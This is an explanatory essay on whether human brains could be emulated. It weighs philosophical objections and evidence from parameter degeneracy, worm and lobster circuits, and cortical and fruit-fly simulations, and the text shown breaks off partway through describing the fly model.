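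Some of these chemicals also spread beyond the synapse. Simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite suggest that neurons could detect a single release of dopamine up to 20 micrometres away. Nitric oxide (which they call nitrous oxide) can pass through membranes and travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. A model of this spread would need the geometry of the spaces between cells as well as the connections.

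The evidence on other omissions is weaker or applies only to some parts of the nervous system. Gap junctions pass electrical current directly between cells, without a chemical transmitter. Whether a map shows them depends on how anatomists prepared and imaged the tissue. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, carry slow waves of calcium, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and help regulate the chemistry around synapses. Electric fields from active neurons can make their neighbours easier or harder to excite, but in most of the brain wide spaces and insulation block this effect. Researchers have reported it, for example, in the olfactory system and in bundles of nerve fibres that have lost their insulation.

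Inside the cell, the processes that switch on some genes and adjust synapses involve so few molecules that a single chance event can alter the result. Synapses and the branches of neurons also change over hours to months, which Sandberg and Bostrom think is probably important for learning.

An emulation may not have to track every molecule. It might represent dopamine as one concentration for each small block of tissue, if the movements of individual molecules average out. Calcium signals in glia take seconds, and a modeller can't eliminate them the way y was eliminated in the example above, because a slow quantity depends on its past values. But a computer can update it less often. New neurons take more than a week to grow, so an emulation that only had to run for a few days could probably leave out their growth.

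In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom judged it very likely that an emulation would need to include undiscovered neuromodulators and ion channels. They thought chemical diffusion and remodelling somewhat likely to be necessary, and glia and electric fields only possibly so. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the functional importance of gap junctions, specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators as poorly understood. They added that most models omit neuromodulation, including most of the fly models that reproduce some known circuit behaviour.

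Zanichelli and colleagues regard what an emulation must include as a strictly empirical question. They propose a "detail-first" strategy: researchers would collect structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and find out which details a faithful model needs. This is sensible, because a modeller who starts with too much detail can remove one element at a time and see what the model can no longer do. However, the result depends on which behaviours the researchers test, and the answer for a fly may not carry over to a human.

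### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum thinks these omissions threaten the main attraction of emulation. If a connectome were enough to reproduce a mind, differences below the level of neurons should not affect psychology. But drugs can rapidly make people sleepy, excited or calm, probably without changing any connections between neurons. Hormones from outside the brain, such as testosterone and cortisol, also affect behaviour.

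A believer in emulation then has two options. One is to become what Mandelbaum calls a subneural functionalist, who holds that the mind depends on functional properties below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. On this view, a mind could still be copied in principle, but the lower the relevant level, the more data an emulation needs. If an emulation had to include individual molecules, he thinks it would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

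The other option is the biological theory of consciousness, which Mandelbaum associates with the philosopher Ned Block. On this view, consciousness requires the specific machinery that brains use, so software could not have it. Block's evidence includes experiments in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then points to, but only three or four in total if they get no cue. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, and that theories equating consciousness with being available for report must be wrong. Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory is "still very much alive", and does not endorse it.

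He also argues that an upload without consciousness might not be useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires. Many philosophers think that beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to cause actions, so an upload without desires might not have beliefs either. Such an upload would be a giant calculator that nobody understood or knew how to motivate.

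The dilemma works well against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not think so. They wrote that modelling all the modulatory interactions was "probably crucial", and the levels the workshop favoured include modulation and chemical concentrations. In Mandelbaum's terms, they were already subneural functionalists. Many levels of detail lie between a connectome and a copy of every molecule, and his evidence from drugs and hormones doesn't show which one is necessary.

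He also claims that subneural functionalism conflicts with the assumption that emulating a brain does not require a total understanding of it. This does not follow, because builders working at a lower level would need more data and computing but would still need to know only the parts and their interactions. His evidence does count against optimistic timetables for emulation.

The argument about motivation applies only to uploads that leave out the chemistry of motivation. An emulation that reproduced the brain's dynamics, including the effects of its modulators, would send the same signals to its muscles. It would therefore still act, even if it lacked feelings.

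### Signal processors and artificial ears

The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop, had earlier argued that most of the brain's physical detail is irrelevant. He was answering the writer Tim Lee, who pointed out that brains, unlike computers, have no design specification. Lee expected small errors in models of neurons to grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

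In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson (2011) replied that brains differ from the weather because evolution designed them to process signals. A signal processor must maintain a reliable relation between certain inputs and outputs. It contains vastly more physical detail than those signals, so a good design must stop the extra detail from interfering. Someone emulating it therefore needs to find only the few dimensions that carry signals and how each part maps its inputs to its outputs.

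As evidence, Hanson cited the 200,000 people who already had artificial ears, which work without simulating the ear's physics in detail. He added that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. He wanted to predict machines that replace human workers, and for that purpose an emulation as good as a mildly drugged human would be enough.

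Lee objected that this was a new claim. Hanson had seemed to say that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, and now he wanted them to identify its key signals first. Hanson answered that they need only decent models of each cell type. He later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that nobody needs to know why those signals work "at higher levels of organization". Hanson's position is consistent and close to the roadmap's, but Lee was right that it requires some theory, since engineers have to decide which of a cell's properties count as signals.

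The comparison with artificial ears is weaker than it looks. Engineers knew what an ear is for, and patients could tell them whether a device worked. An artificial ear also sends its signals to a living brain, which learns to interpret them over weeks or months. An emulation would have no healthy brain to correct for its errors. The brain's internal signals also feed back on one another, so an error in one part can return to that part as input.

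Evolution may not have separated signals from other processes as cleanly as a hardware engineer would. Sandberg and Bostrom note that nitric oxide is thought mainly to regulate the brain's blood supply but may also play a role in memory. Glia, too, may combine housekeeping with signalling. Hanson's point that a working brain must tolerate some disturbance is still a good reason to expect that many details don't matter. But we can't tell from it which details those are, and he concedes that nobody knows how many dimensions an emulation would need.

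His evidence from drugs is the same kind Mandelbaum uses to reach the opposite conclusion. The two conclusions are compatible, because a drug can change someone's mood a great deal while leaving them able to do their job. How much detail an emulation needs depends on whether it has to do a job or preserve a personality.

### What neuroscientists think stores a memory

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Andrew McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra surveyed 312 neuroscientists, both memory experts and others, for a 2025 study in *PLOS One*, which Gizmodo describes in *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead*. They report, in a passage quoted in BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain*, that 70.5% agreed that connectivity patterns and synaptic strengths primarily maintain long-term memories. But there was "no clear consensus" on which specific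 features or scales are critical.

Zeleznikow-Johnston's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports that the typical survey respondent gave a 40% probability that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories and that someone could eventually upload it. The median respondent expected a human emulation around 2125. The researchers had first shown respondents published findings on the best-validated preservation method, and this may have influenced the answers. McKenzie's *How likely is brain preservation to work* explains that this method fixes brain tissue with chemicals before cooling it.

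These results support the emulator's hope that the information is in the brain's structure, but they only summarize expert opinion, and they concern storage rather than recall. A model built from a preserved brain could fail to recall anything its owner had learned, even if the brain still contained all of it, because recall also depends on how the neurons behave. A map of connections doesn't directly show even the strength of the synapses.

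### Analogue signals and wild noise

In *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Corry Shores (2011) raises a doubt that applies at every level in the table. Digital computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, whereas many quantities in the brain seem to vary continuously. A spike either happens or it doesn't, but the interval between spikes and the strength of a synapse can take any value. Shores suggests that a digital emulation might even feel different from the inside, much as some audiophiles say that digital recordings sound unnatural.

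Sandberg and Bostrom reply that noise limits how much of this precision a brain could use. If a signal varies over one millivolt and random fluctuations of ten microvolts blur it, the brain can tell apart only about 100 values. Seven binary digits can represent 128 values, and computers routinely use 32 or 64 digits, so the model's rounding errors would be far smaller than the noise already in the brain.

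Shores accepts that this deals with precision but thinks it overlooks the function of noise. He cites A. F. Murray (1991), who found that analogue noise helped neural networks learn because errors let them explore new connection strengths. This result shows only that randomness can be useful. A computer can add random noise to a model in steps finer than the brain could detect, and researchers often do this when training artificial networks on digital computers. Shores would need a case where the benefit came from continuity rather than randomness.

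He also argues that the brain's noise may be too irregular to imitate. Some studies find that it has a 1/f pattern, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild", meaning that extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve and that each event affects later ones. But a 1/f pattern describes how fluctuations are spread over time, not how often extreme values occur. Computers can generate both 1/f noise and noise with frequent extremes. The concentrations of charged particles on either side of a neuron's membrane also limit how far its voltage can fluctuate.

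As Shores says, wild noise would make an emulation drift away from the original person, but ordinary noise would do the same. Even the same brain, if it could be run twice from the same starting point, would behave differently each time. The roadmap requires only that the emulation behave within the range expected of the original. A more serious problem would arise if some of what looks like noise is a signal nobody has identified, because a model that replaced it with random numbers would behave wrongly even though its statistics were right.

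Shores also objects more directly to the claim that a brain can be copied without being understood. If everything in the brain depends on everything else, he suggests, programmers would have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. But dense connections alone do not show this. A neuron with 10,000 inputs still responds only to what reaches it, and a model can calculate that response without any description of the whole brain. The objection would succeed if the whole changed the rules governing its parts, which would be strong emergence.

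### Whether the model needs a body

Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to need only some parts of the body. The spinal cord is a good candidate for inclusion because it does some learning of its own. An emulation with a generic cord might spend months effectively paralysed while it adapted. The cord has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so including it would add almost nothing to the computation required.

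Sandberg and Bostrom also propose a body simulator, which would turn the emulation's motor signals into movements and send back sensations from a virtual world. An emulation might work briefly without one, but people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual problems within days. The simulator would also have to supply some of the body's chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this part to be relatively simple, because the body contains roughly 2,000 to 2,500 small-molecule compounds, whose levels mostly change no faster than once a second.

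Supporters of the enactive view hold that experience is an activity of the whole organism, body included, as it regulates itself and deals with its surroundings. Gallagher, Hutto and colleagues argue in *The brain as part of an enactive system* that evolution shaped the brain as part of a living body with grasping hands and an upright posture. Block defends the opposing view that the body affects experience only through its effects on the brain. On his view, if a brain came to be in the right state by chance, without a body, the experience would still occur.

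Philosophers often illustrate Block's view with a brain kept in a vat and stimulated by a supercomputer. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that such a vat would need to circulate fluid that delivered oxygen and glucose and removed waste. Active neurons need more blood within moments, so the supply would have to respond to each small region's activity as it happened. An outside controller could not set the supply in advance, because the brain generates much of its own activity. The brain would also have to regulate the vat, as it normally regulates the heart and lungs.

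They argue that by this point the vat has become a substitute body. Cosmelli and Thompson (2012) define a body as a self-regulating system with its own internal processes that can sense and act on the outside world, so a body need not be made of flesh. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that we should assume by default that consciousness depends on the body as well as the brain.

One reply is that a mind may need a body without being partly made of one. A brain needs oxygen, but that doesn't make oxygen delivery part of thinking. According to Hanna's *Minding the Body*, Andy Clark similarly distinguishes the machinery of consciousness from its causal supports. Clark's argument depends partly on speed. If conscious experience requires very fast processing, and the body smooths out fast changes before they reach the brain, then the body is too slow to be part of the machinery. The same smoothing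 would help an emulator, since a coarse model of the body could send the brain nearly the same signals as a detailed one.

Another reply is to simulate the body as well. Mandelbaum, despite his doubts about emulation, says that embodiment is "not a deep obstacle", because anyone who could copy a whole brain could surely add sensory inputs, motor outputs and some objects to interact with. This doesn't fully answer Thompson and Cosmelli's argument, which is also about blood flow, chemistry and the way brain and body regulate each other. But much of what their vat does is keep tissue alive, and a simulated neuron won't die if nobody simulates its oxygen, so an emulation needs to include only the bodily processes that change what the neurons do.

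The enactive argument implies that reproducing behaviour would require modelling more than the brain, but not that it would be impossible. The argument could do more damage to the case for an emulation having experiences, if feeling anything requires life-sustaining processes that are real rather than simulated. Either way, the builders would have to decide which loops between brain and body to keep. For example, a simulated heart wouldn't have to pump anything, but it would probably have to beat faster when the emulated brain was frightened, and the brain would have to be able to sense the change.

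## Whether unmeasured values can be set without a theory of function

The builders of an emulation must set a value for everything they include, from the threshold of every neuron to the strength of every synapse. A scan of dead tissue shows few of these values directly. The dispute over whether anyone can copy a brain without understanding it is largely about how researchers could find the rest.

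### From a scan to a running model

An electron microscope shows the outline of each neuron and the position and size of its synapses. The simplest spiking models also need the following values, which the microscope does not show.

| Number in the model | What the scan shows | What researchers must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a connection | The number and size of the synapses | How much current each synapse passes |
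| Sign of a connection | Some visual clues | Whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron |
| Time constant | The area of the membrane, and so roughly how much charge it stores | How many channels leak charge, and how fast |
| Threshold | Very little | The densities of several kinds of ion channel |

Researchers usually estimate unmeasured values by fitting. They guess the values, run the model and compare its activity with a recording from living tissue. Then they adjust the values to reduce the error, and repeat until the error stops shrinking.

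Suppose a neuron follows a very simple rule:

firing rate = gain × weight × input

The weight is the strength of the synapse, and the gain is how strongly the neuron responds to the input that gets through. A recording shows that the neuron fires at 6 times its input. The modeller's first guess, a gain of 2 and a weight of 2, gives only 4 times the input. Raising the weight to 3 removes the error, but so would raising the gain to 3 instead, or using a gain of 6 with a weight of 1.

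This is a simple case of degeneracy. A gain of 2 with a weight of 3 gives the same rate for every input as a gain of 6 with a weight of 1, so repeating the recording with other inputs doesn't help. But if a drug adds 1 to the weight, the first neuron fires at 2 × 4 = 8 times its input and the second at 6 × 2 = 12 times. A model with the wrong pair would therefore give the correct rates only until the drug was taken.

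A researcher who knew how much the drug changed the synapse's weight could work out both the gain and the weight from recordings with and without the drug. The gain is the change in the multiple divided by the change in the weight, which comes to 2 for the first neuron and 6 for the second. Measuring the current that reaches the neuron, which is weight × input, would also work, and neither method requires knowing what the neuron is for.

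### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Neuroscientists have studied degeneracy most closely in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. Neuroscientists know this circuit's wiring and can tell at once whether the rhythm is right.

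Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit as three model neurons with seven synapses. They chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, all of which behaved realistically in isolation, giving 150 trios. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from absent to nearly overwhelming, giving 135,000 combinations of strengths. They ran every trio with every combination, a total of 20,250,000 circuits, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

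About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total. Each of the 150 trios passed with at least one set of synapses. In the circuits that passed, six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, but the synapse from the second neuron to the third was almost always weak or absent.

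The criteria could have been too loose, so the researchers also picked three successful circuits, one with a fast rhythm, one medium and one slow, and looked for others that differed from one of them by less than 10% on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, respectively. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the entire range.

This result is partly good news for emulation, because a lobster evidently doesn't need one exact set of values, and a model of a typical lobster may not need one either. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed. The values have to suit one another, so a researcher can't tell whether a value is right by looking at it alone.

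Prinz and colleagues also showed that a perfect map of the synapses would not be enough to predict a circuit's activity. Five of their circuits had the same seven synaptic strengths but different neurons. One produced a normal rhythm, another reversed the order of two bursts, and in a third two of the neurons fell silent. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in 100 different models with similar rhythms, the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. In this circuit at least, a modeller would therefore need to set the channel values, which a connectome leaves out, more accurately than the synaptic strengths.

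*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason for degeneracy. A circuit has many more adjustable values than its output has independent features, so many different circuits must produce the same output. Disturbing the circuits, for example by injecting current, can reveal their differences. Similarly, an emulation of a person could match the original in ordinary conditions but respond differently to coffee or a fever.

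### When the average neuron doesn't work

A modeller who can't measure a particular neuron might use average values for its type. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed how this can go wrong. They first measured three potassium conductances, which reflect how easily potassium passes through the membrane, in the same identified neuron from 22 crab preparations. The highest values were about three to four times the lowest, even though this type of neuron has a characteristic firing pattern.

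To test the effect of averaging such data, the researchers built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired bursts containing a single spike. The researchers treated these 164 as if they were measurements of one type of neuron in different animals. A new model built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst.

This happens because a second spike needs both a large sodium conductance to start it and a large potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first spike. If either is low, the neuron fires only once. One single-spike model had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. Neither conductance is low at the midpoint, 225 and 60. One of the 2,000 models had almost exactly those two values, though its other conductances were different, and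 it fired more than one spike per burst.

Adding realistic variation around the average didn't solve the problem. The researchers drew 500 more models from within one standard deviation of the average, using the measured correlations between conductances to define that range. Only 28% fired single-spike bursts. Linear correlations can't describe the L-shaped region where the working neurons lie.

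This is a problem for any plan to fill in a scanned brain from a library of cell types. Koene expected that converting scans into models would rely partly on such libraries when no recordings were available. A library would have to store combinations of values found together in real neurons, which are harder to collect than averages. Saska and Nowotny (2016), in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*, point out that physiologists often measure different channels in separate cells because they can't fully wash out many channel-blocking drugs. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several components in the same preparation, although they acknowledge this can be technically difficult. They also note that averaging often works, as it did for their models with two or more spikes per burst.

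### What recordings add to a connectome

Nobody can measure every channel in every neuron of a large brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how far a connectome and some recordings could make up for the missing measurements. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stood for a real nervous system. The student had the same connections as the teacher but different neuron and synapse properties, as a model built from a scan would.

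The connectome was often not enough to determine the student's internal activity, which could differ from the teacher's even when the student matched the teacher on a task. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove this ambiguity, so that the student also predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons. This is possible because neurons in a network affect one another, so an unrecorded neuron with the wrong gain sends the wrong signals to recorded neurons.

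This is encouraging for emulation, since the method extracts the missing values from activity without any explanation of what the network does. However, the teacher was an artificial network, and the student already had the right kind of equation for every neuron, so only the numbers were missing. If a real brain used a chemical signal that the student's equations left out, no choice of numbers would fully make up for it.

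Researchers can also set unmeasured values using a theory of function instead of recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained its unknown values on the task of detecting motion. The trained network predicted activity in real neurons. But the researchers had to know that the circuit detects motion, and emulation was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete says the challenge is to extend such methods to the whole brain, where nobody knows exactly what most circuits do.

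### The worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* should be a good test case. It has only 302 neurons, its wiring has been known for decades, and its body is transparent, so researchers can watch its neurons while it is alive. Yet Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute in an article that refers to research from 2025, says scientists still have not succeeded in emulating its brain activity. No working emulation appears to exist as of 2026.

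Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure is weak evidence for this, since few people have tried and they may have used the wrong models. Randi and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and imaged the responses of the others. They measured how signals travelled between more than 20,000 pairs of neurons and compared the results with predictions from the anatomy.

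The worms' wiring did not fully match how their neurons responded to one another, since some neurons responded without any direct connection. Some of these responses disappeared in mutant worms that could not release certain chemical messengers normally, which showed that part of the signalling takes place outside synapses. Some of this signalling took effect in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat it as a slow change in the background.

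The experiment counts against emulation from anatomy but supports emulation from measurement. Randi and colleagues found the missing signals without a theory of what the worm was doing, by stimulating each neuron and recording what happened. The resulting map predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. The map was still far from an emulation. It combined data from many worms, which risks the averaging problem Golowasch and colleagues found, and it showed only the effects of activating one neuron at a time.

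The worm may also be a less useful guide to larger brains than its size suggests. In the 2014 interview, Koene told Muehlhauser that its neurons don't spike and that each is a distinct type with its own sophisticated job, so he compared them to 302 brain regions. Large brains have many similar neurons, so an error in one may matter less. Deng thinks the worm is still the best place to start, and proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole nervous system as the animal behaves.

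### Two of Byrnes's examples

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, doubts that more measurement will be enough. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he contrasts two programs. One would be an enormous list of neurons, with the measured properties and connections of each. The other, which he considers more realistic, would consist of humanly understandable learning algorithms, filled in with what a particular person had learned. Building either would start with a human connectome, but only the second would require researchers to work out how the brain functions.

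One of his examples is the release of breast milk. While a mother suckles her young, neurons in her hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. This pattern is easy to describe, but the physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades finding out how the neurons coordinate, because no synapses or electrical junctions connect them. In Leng's 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the tissue.

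Byrnes points out that these neurons are unusually easy to study and that the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to reproduce. Builders who didn't know about the reflex would have had a much harder time. They might have built a model without the dendritic signals and never noticed.

The example shows that builders need to know which behaviour to test, but they may not need to know its purpose. Someone who didn't know that the neurons had anything to do with milk could still see the bursts in recordings, and a model without the dendritic signals would fail to reproduce them. But the researchers would have to record during suckling, because at other times they would see nothing unusual. And if they found that the model was wrong, they still wouldn't know to look for chemicals released by dendrites.

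Another example is taste aversion, in which an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later avoids that food in future. Byrnes cites Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), who found two molecular processes that seem to bridge the gap between the taste and the sickness. A new taste sets them off in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, after 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight.

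This is a problem for anyone who characterises a neuron by recording its response to the last few seconds of input. Two neurons in different animals might have the same voltage and receive the same signals but respond differently because one of the animals tasted something new five hours ago. In the roadmap's notation, the state x(t) is missing a variable, so no update function f can be correct. A modeller could easily mistake the resulting inconsistency in the data for noise.

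Taste aversion may not matter much to someone who wants a copy of a human mind. Byrnes suspects that it belongs to a broader class, and suggests that people recall an idea more easily if they last thought about it three hours ago rather than yesterday. He remembers reading about a possible molecular mechanism for this but couldn't find the paper, so this part of the argument is speculative.

He also claims more generally that an unexplained model is very hard to repair. Until a simulation reproduces the right high-level behaviour, he writes, its builders "just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". This is too strong, since they could compare the model with recordings from each brain region and look for the first place where the two diverge. But it is fair when the error comes from something nobody has measured.

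Byrnes also argues that studying components may not be much less work than studying functions. Brains contain many odd components, such as a junction in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two. He thinks there can be at most a few thousand functional parts to understand, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. But the genome has to specify the types of component too, so the same argument limits their number and at best suggests that the two approaches involve similar amounts of work.

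### Small boxes and their signals

Koene would apply system identification to small pieces of tissue, treating each as a black box. As an example of the method, he pointed Muehlhauser to the Volterra expansions that Ted Berger uses in his neural prostheses. A Volterra expansion describes a system's present output in terms of its past inputs:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a)·x(t − a) + ΣΣ k₂(a, b)·x(t − a)·x(t − b) + …

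Here x is the input, y is the output and k₀ is the output without any input. The k₁ terms give the effect of a spike that arrived a milliseconds ago, and the k₂ terms give the extra effect of a pair of spikes. For example, if each of two spikes alone would raise the output by 1, but together they raise it by 3, the k₂ terms supply the extra 1. Researchers record x and y and fit the values of k to get an equation that predicts the box's output but doesn't explain it.

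Small boxes also reduce degeneracy. Someone who records only the input and output of the simple neuron described earlier can't separate its gain from its weight. If the synapse is one box and the rest of the neuron another, also recording the signal between them gives both values.

The method still depends on choosing the right signals and a long enough history. Researchers who recorded only spikes from one of Leng's oxytocin neurons would miss the crucial chemicals. An expansion that covers one second in one-millisecond steps has 1,000 single-spike terms and about half a million pairs. Covering the eight hours relevant to taste aversion at that resolution would require about 29 million single terms and 400 trillion pairs. A modeller could use much coarser steps for the distant past, but would first have to discover that the distant past mattered.

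Koene recommended starting with something like the retina, and warned that models of arbitrarily chosen pieces would be hard to validate. He put more weight on this problem in a later podcast interview with Paul Middlebrooks, saying that scanning a brain and assembling the known mechanisms sounded a bit naive because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data and are using the right model. To test a model of someone's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, they would need to know a good deal about how human hippocampi work. They wouldn't need to understand everything about that person's hippocampus, because the scan would supply the individual details.

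### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a broader objection in a 2011 article about forecasts of superhuman AI. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress because each discovery about the brain reveals more to explain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look.

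Allen and Greaves thought the need to understand brain function would hold back emulation. Overcoming Bias' *Allen & Greaves On Ems* quotes their argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also need to know how everything functions together. They added that researchers had tried hundreds of times to link simulated neurons, and that an adequate simulation always required extensive knowledge of the neurons' functional roles.

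Hanson replied in the same post that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a bird's body would fly, and that only engineers who leave things out need to know which omissions are safe. We can play a recording of a song without understanding music. He expected that within a century computers would be powerful enough to simulate whole brains in low-level detail.

Allen and Greaves are right that an anatomical diagram isn't enough, because it doesn't include the strength of the muscles or the stiffness of the feathers. Hanson is also right that someone who had those numbers and a good model of air could simulate flight without a theory of it. But faster computers don't provide the missing measurements. Degeneracy comes from a lack of data, and a more detailed model makes it worse unless researchers can also measure the extra values.

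The comparison with a song has a similar weakness, because a recording only has to reproduce one sequence of sounds, while an emulation has to respond correctly to situations that never occurred while the brain was being recorded. The failed attempts that Allen and Greaves describe are more relevant, but they relied on the methods available in 2011, when modellers did much of the fitting by hand.

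### How far automated fitting can replace theory

Modellers can now search for values automatically and find out which ones their data don't determine. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes one such method and applies it to a model of the crab's pyloric circuit with 31 unknown values. Researchers simulate a circuit with many different sets of values and train a neural network to infer the values from the simulated activity. Given a real recording, the network then estimates how probable different combinations of values are. This shows modellers which combinations produce similar activity, and so which measurement to make next, though it doesn't remove the degeneracy.

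Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence against Allen's pessimism in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, a study done partly at the Allen Institute, which he founded. They combined data on wiring, synapses, individual cells and activity to build a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons. Their simulator calculates how a small change in each value would affect the error, so a computer can adjust many values at once. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor. They trained the model only on brief responses to moving stripes, but it also gave realistic responses to new contrasts and natural scenes.

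The researchers didn't have to specify in the model how the cortex recognises anything. But they chose the stimuli and tests based on the long-known fact that cells in this region respond to stripes and edges. The model also combines data from different experiments, so it represents a typical piece of mouse cortex rather than that of a particular mouse.

A model that predicts normal activity well may not predict the effects of a disturbance, just as the simple neuron's two solutions diverged after the drug. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted networks to recordings, then tested how well they predicted the effects of using light to switch selected neurons on or off. Generic networks did poorly. Some biological constraints, such as realistic connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions both in simulated data and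 in mice. These constraints describe the circuit's parts, so a modeller can impose them without knowing what the circuit computes.

The builders of an emulation therefore must understand components well enough to know which signals neurons use, how long their effects last and which values occur together. Automated fitting doesn't replace this knowledge, because it can only choose among the possibilities the equations allow. Hanson and the roadmap accept that components must be understood, and the evidence from lobsters, crabs and worms shows how much there is to understand.

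Understanding what circuits do is useful mainly when data are scarce. Knowing that a circuit detects motion can help researchers set values that nobody has measured, and knowing about suckling helps them decide when to record. Enough recordings and disturbances could in principle replace this understanding, as they did when Randi and colleagues mapped the worm's signals. But nobody can test a brain under every condition, so researchers have to judge which conditions matter. Byrnes is right that some understanding is needed, but this judgment requires much less than his program of readable algorithms.

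These experiments don't suggest that builders would need a theory of cognition to set the values. They could fit a model of a neuron in the hippocampus without knowing how people reason, if they could record enough of the neuron's inputs and outputs and disturb it in enough ways. In animals, researchers can do this for some neurons and then scan the same brain. A preserved human brain has no activity to record, so its unmeasured values would have to come from rules learned on other brains. Those rules could cover only the properties that someone had thought to measure.

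## What simulations of reconstructed brains have produced

Several groups have simulated whole brains, or large parts of them, without complete measurements. They inferred the missing values, used the same value for every neuron, or left some features out. Their results show how much such models can do despite these gaps, and how much researchers must do to make them work.

### Blue Brain and Spaun

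In 2015, Henry Markram and colleagues at the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, which describes a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Each neuron has a realistic branching shape and its own ion channels, which puts the model at about level 5 in the roadmap's table. The researchers filled the volume with neurons and decided which ones connected using rules based on a limited number of measurements, rather than copying the wiring from a connectome.

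"Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry" argues that sparse data could be enough to reconstruct a circuit, because the model's activity matched several experiments that had not been used to tune it. For example, changing the simulated calcium level switched the network between synchronized and unsynchronized firing. The model matched recordings from rat cortex, but it had no body and performed no task, so these comparisons did not test whether it could do what the cortex does for a rat.

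Chris Eliasmith and colleagues had taken the opposite approach in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). They decided what each group of neurons should represent and compute, then calculated the connection strengths needed. Their model, Spaun, has 2.5 million simple spiking neurons, a simulated eye and a simulated arm that writes its answers. It performs eight tasks, including recognising digits, counting, recalling lists and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. When it recalls a list, it makes more mistakes in the middle than at the ends, as people do. They thought Spaun showed how neural activity could produce behaviour, and that earlier large simulations had not.

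A third of a cubic millimetre of real cortex wouldn't perform a task on its own, so the failure of a simulation that size to perform one doesn't show that function comes from design rather than detail. A fair test needs a complete nervous system with its measured wiring, from the senses to the motor neurons. The fruit fly *Drosophila* now comes closest to providing one.

### A fly brain built from synapse counts

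Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and a threshold of −45. Only the connections differ. The strength of a connection is:

w = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

Here n is the number of synapses, and s is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Software identifies the neuron's transmitter from the microscope images and uses it to predict the sign.

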